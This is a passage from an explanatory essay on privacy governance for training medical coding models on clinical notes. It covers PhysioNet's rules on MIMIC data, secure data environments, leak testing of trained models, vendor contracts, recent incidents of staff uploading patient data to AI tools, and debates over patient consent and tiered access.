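PhysioNet has also tightened its advice on hosted language models, which run on another company's computers. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) reminded users that the agreement prohibits sending the data to companies such as OpenAI, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review turned off. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends models that researchers run themselves. Anyone who still uses a hosted model must make sure that the company does not keep the notes, train on them or let its staff read them.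 A promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the company's systems may still log or temporarily store text. PhysioNet advises against using any service if the user can't fully verify what it does.

The 2025 notice is somewhat inconsistent because it repeats that the agreement forbids sending the data to third parties through their APIs, then sets conditions for doing so. PhysioNet may not count it as sharing when a service keeps no data and shows the notes to nobody. Either way, the researcher is responsible for complying. These rules matter for medical coding because the best results without fine-tuning have come from large hosted models such as Claude.

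Trained models come under similar restrictions. According to PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), developers should treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the notes. Developers should therefore not post a coding model trained on MIMIC-IV on a public download site, even though American privacy law treats the notes themselves as de-identified.

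### Working inside a secure data environment

Ford and colleagues compare the two kinds of access to two kinds of library. Downloading is like borrowing a book, while a secure data environment is like a reference library, where readers use the books but leave them on the premises. British environments generally follow the Five Safes, a set of principles from the Office for National Statistics:

- **Safe data:** users get only the de-identified data their project needs.
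- **Safe projects:** someone has approved the purpose.
- **Safe people:** users have had training, and they and their employers have signed an agreement.
- **Safe settings:** the data holder controls the computers, can see what users do and can end their access at any time.
- **Safe outputs:** staff check results before they leave.

Linkage attacks are much harder in a secure data environment because users cannot bring in other data without approval. They could not match 100,000 summaries against a voter roll or stolen insurance claims. If the environment has no internet access, an AI agent can't search the web for clues either.

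A person can still read one summary, remember the ferry pilot with Wilson's disease and search for her at home. This identifies only one patient at a time, and they would first have to get a project approved and pass the checks on users. Ford and colleagues point out that developers of clinical language software commonly read a sample of notes, because someone has to mark the relevant words to create training examples. Coding models need less of this marking because billing staff have already supplied the codes. A hospital could therefore let a team train on 100,000 summaries but read only a few hundred.

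Some American institutions rely so heavily on a secure data warehouse that they let approved researchers use fully identified records inside it. This avoids losing medical content that de-identification would remove by mistake, but a model trained on these records can learn names, so the decision about what may leave the warehouse becomes more important.

### Checking a model before it leaves

Output checks work well for the tables and graphs that most health research produces, because staff can see when a table row describes only one patient and ask the researchers to merge it with another. Nobody can identify patient information in a model's parameters just by reading them.

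Model files are also large enough that a dishonest user could in principle hide a whole collection of notes in a file that looked like a coding model. A billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes. All 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, at about 10,000 characters each, come to 3.3 gigabytes of plain text and would probably compress to about 1 gigabyte. Staff could make it harder to hide notes this way by reading the training code, running it themselves and releasing only the result.

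Accidental memorisation is more likely than smuggling, and staff can test for it with published attacks. For a classifier, they could measure how many training notes an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 notes that weren't used in training, reporting the results for patients with rare codes separately. They should also check the list of codes for any that only one patient had. For a language model, they could prompt it with the openings of training notes, or the details on an appointment reminder, and compare what it writes with the patients' real notes. They should repeat the test on notes left out of training, for comparison.

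The environment's staff are better placed than the developer to run these tests because they know which notes the model trained on and gain nothing if it passes. But testing takes expertise and computing power.

A model that fails could still be useful if the data holder kept it inside the environment and let hospitals send in new notes and receive only codes. Attackers would then have no access to its parameters or probabilities. PhysioNet instead shares a model only with people who are already allowed to read its training notes. Any text the model has memorised then reveals little that they couldn't look up, but hospitals outside the agreement can't use the model.

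### What a contract with a coding vendor should settle

HIPAA requires a contract between a hospital and a vendor that handles its PHI, but leaves much about model training for the two parties to decide. A cautious hospital might ask for the following terms.

| Term | Question | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | May the vendor use the notes for anything except this hospital's coding? | Only for projects the hospital has approved in writing |
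| De-identification rights | May the vendor de-identify notes and keep the result? | Only by an agreed method, with a sample check and a ban on re-identification |
| Retention | How long may the vendor keep notes, prompts, logs and backups? | A fixed period for each, including at subcontractors |
| Deletion | What must the vendor delete, and how will it prove this? | All copies and intermediate training files, with written confirmation |
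| Ownership of model weights | Who keeps the learned parameters when the contract ends? | The hospital keeps them, or the vendor deletes them |
| Audit | What may the hospital inspect? | Access logs, lists of training data and the results of leak tests |
| Breach notice | How quickly must the vendor report a problem? | Within days, including leaks through a model or an unapproved AI tool |

Model weights are the hardest item to settle after a hospital leaves a shared training arrangement. If a vendor has trained one model on notes from ten hospitals and one leaves, the vendor can easily delete that hospital's notes from a database but can't pick out the parameters that came from them. Retraining without the notes would solve this but is expensive, so the contract should specify whether the vendor must retrain and who pays.

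HIPAA gives a vendor at most 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital. A contract can shorten this period, but not the time it takes to discover the breach. In a recent case, an intruder got into patient information at Solventum, a company that sells medical coding software, on or around 29 March 2026. According to NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notification of Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2026), Solventum told the New York hospital system on 21 April, about 23 days later, and the public notice followed on 11 June. The intruder had access to names, addresses, birth dates, record numbers, medical histories and diagnoses.

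Akrivia Health, a British company, works under a more restrictive arrangement with 20 English mental health trusts. Each trust decides which data the company extracts and how to de-identify them, and runs its own committee to approve research. The company's language-processing software turns the notes into structured data, and the trusts' researchers usually see only the structured version.

### When staff put records into an AI tool

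Two American hospitals announced in autumn 2026 that people had put patient information into AI tools against the rules. Neither incident involved a coding model, but people on a coding project could break the rules in the same ways.

At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, people working on radiology research entered patients' information into AI tools without their permission, in violation of the institution's privacy policies. The institution learned of this on 6 September and published a notice on 5 November, as Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (2026). The data included medical record numbers, image reference numbers, dates and times of service, the names of facilities and providers, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or phone numbers.

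Removing the names had not de-identified these data, because Safe Harbor also requires the removal of record numbers and full dates. An outsider could do little with a record number alone, but anyone with access to the hospital's files could use it to find the patient immediately. Weill Cornell found no evidence of unauthorised access or misuse. It suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

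Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Maryland notified 3,182 patients after an employee uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool, according to Diaz's *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (2026). A Chinese-language newspaper report, 星島日報's *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (2026), describes a spreadsheet of patients admitted between May and September that listed their names, admission dates, record and account numbers, departments, prescribed drugs and providers.

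The employee deleted the file and prompts from the tool's history, and the hospital asked the company behind the tool to erase its copy. The hospital sent letters from 22 October offering a year of free credit monitoring. Credit monitoring could reveal financial fraud, but it would not help a patient whose employer learned about a prescription.

An access committee could not have prevented the Bayview upload if nobody had asked it for data. The employee already had the spreadsheet and needed only a web browser to upload it. Such uploads can also happen during approved studies. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, announced that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May during a study that a review board had approved. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and some details of orthopaedic care.

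All three institutions responded with more training or a review of their training and policies. Technical controls could help more, because they don't depend on everyone remembering the rules. USA Health, a hospital system, blocks its own machines from sending information that looks like PHI to services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a filter can't protect a file on a personal laptop. Like de-identification software, it would probably stop a column of record numbers but might let through "58-year-old ferry pilot with Wilson's disease".

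### Should patients have to agree?

Many patients don't know whether hospitals use AI in their care. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. In the survey, 16% said a health care provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought this had never happened, and 46% didn't know. Yet 72% said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them, and 56% wanted to know even if AI only scheduled an appointment.

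Pew asked about the use of AI in patients' care, so its survey does not show how many people would agree to have AI trained on their notes. A British citizens' jury considered a closer question, and after learning about the subject, its members supported sharing free-text notes for research, Ford and colleagues report. They wanted public information about how and when researchers use the notes, a role for patients in decisions, and continuing improvements in the technology. In another study, a patient representative called the failure to use free text an "atrocious waste". Some people in other consultations worried that mistakes in their notes would misrepresent them, and some objected to commercial access, so support for medical research may not extend to a company's billing software.

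The case for individual permission is that patients tell doctors private things to get treated. Ms Calloway gains nothing directly from a coding model, and she knows better than any committee how it would harm her if colleagues learned of her disease. Asking her is the only way to be sure she accepts the risk.

But requiring permission can make a model worse for patients with rare diseases. If each of the three or so patients with Wilson's disease in a collection of 100,000 had a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance of keeping all three would be 0.6³, or 22%. If some groups refused more often than others, the training data would also contain fewer examples of their illnesses. Having patients sign a consent form with their other admission paperwork would avoid some of the expense of contacting them later, but few would read it carefully.

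An opt-out lets patients refuse while keeping most of the notes. But patients can use it only if they know about it, and the Pew figures suggest that many would not. The English opt-out also does not cover anonymous data, and opting out does not remove a patient's influence from a model that has already been trained.

Supporters of public-interest use with oversight would let an independent body decide for everyone. Few patients can judge the risk of membership inference, while a committee can take expert advice and impose conditions that an individual could not negotiate. Ford and colleagues add that leaving notes unused does harm. Some fields, especially mental health, record much of their important information only as text, so research limited to structured data would neglect patients in those fields.

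The organisations that want the data may also be the ones that define the public interest. In the dispute over Foresight, family doctors questioned whether permission for pandemic research covered training a national AI model. If patients come to feel that promises about their notes can be reinterpreted, they may tell their doctors less, which could harm their care. Oversight is therefore more convincing when patients have real power in it, as they do at CRIS.

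Ashoo also cites Mello and colleagues, who argue that a doctor's duty to tell patients about AI use depends on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients can do anything meaningful with the information. Applied to training, this test would require little disclosure, because training poses no physical risk and most patients have no way to refuse. Their inability to refuse seems a poor reason not to tell them, since a hospital could escape the duty by offering no choice. The test also leaves out harm to privacy, which is the main concern here.

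A hospital that trains a model for its own use in a secure setting has a fairly good case for relying on oversight and a well-publicised opt-out instead of asking each patient for permission. The case for individual permission is stronger when a company wants to use the notes in a product it will sell, because patients get less of the benefit and have less reason to expect their notes to be used that way.

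### Should access depend on the risk?

Jiang and colleagues, who ran the simulated attack on New York notes, think hospitals should stop assuming that de-identified notes are safe to share. They propose stricter access controls for data with a higher risk of re-identification, including closer vetting and regular audits by trusted third parties. Patients would have a right to know when and how others use their data, and hospitals would tell them that de-identification reduces the risk of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it. Data holders would test whether a dataset was useful enough to justify the risk before sharing it. The researchers argue that the market for de-identified notes, which they put at several billion dollars, discourages hospitals from adopting these measures voluntarily.

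Ford and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe de-identification as one of several layers of protection, so an attacker would have to get past all of them, and they want more researchers to have access to notes in secure data environments.

Both groups reject relying on de-identification alone, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues mainly criticise the American practice of de-identifying notes and then releasing them. Their re-identification attack needs an outside list of patients, which a secure data environment would keep away from the notes.

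Tiered access would be most useful where hospitals still send notes out, but it would require measuring each note's re-identification risk, which Ford and colleagues doubt is possible for free text. A hospital could instead look for rough signs of risk, such as a rare diagnosis, a small town or many notes about one patient, and keep those records in a secure data environment. Ms Calloway's summary would then stay there, but so would many of the rare cases that coding models most need, so the downloadable notes would be less useful for training.

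Audits would be easiest in a secure data environment, where the data holder already records what users do. Auditing downloads would mean inspecting users' own computers, and an auditor might still miss a hidden copy. Jiang and colleagues also recommend digital watermarks, which let others trace where a dataset came from. A hospital could, for example, give each recipient a version with different substitute names. If one version appeared online, the hospital would know who had received it, though the patients' information would already be public.

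The usefulness test works especially well for coding models because large prompted models provide a baseline. Before releasing 100,000 summaries, a hospital could have the team train a model on a few thousand inside a secure data environment and compare it with a prompted model on the same test notes. A small sample can't predict exactly what the full collection would add, especially for rare codes. But if the trained model's accuracy stayed below the prompted model's and barely improved as the sample grew, the team would have a weak case for more notes.

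A secure data environment does not by itself give patients the right to know. The simplest way to provide it would be to publish a list of approved projects, with their purposes, the companies involved and the results, much as the citizens' jury wanted. To tell Ms Calloway which projects used her summary, the hospital would have to keep a record linking each project to its patients. That record would need protection too, because a list of patients in a study of addiction or HIV reveals something about everyone on it.
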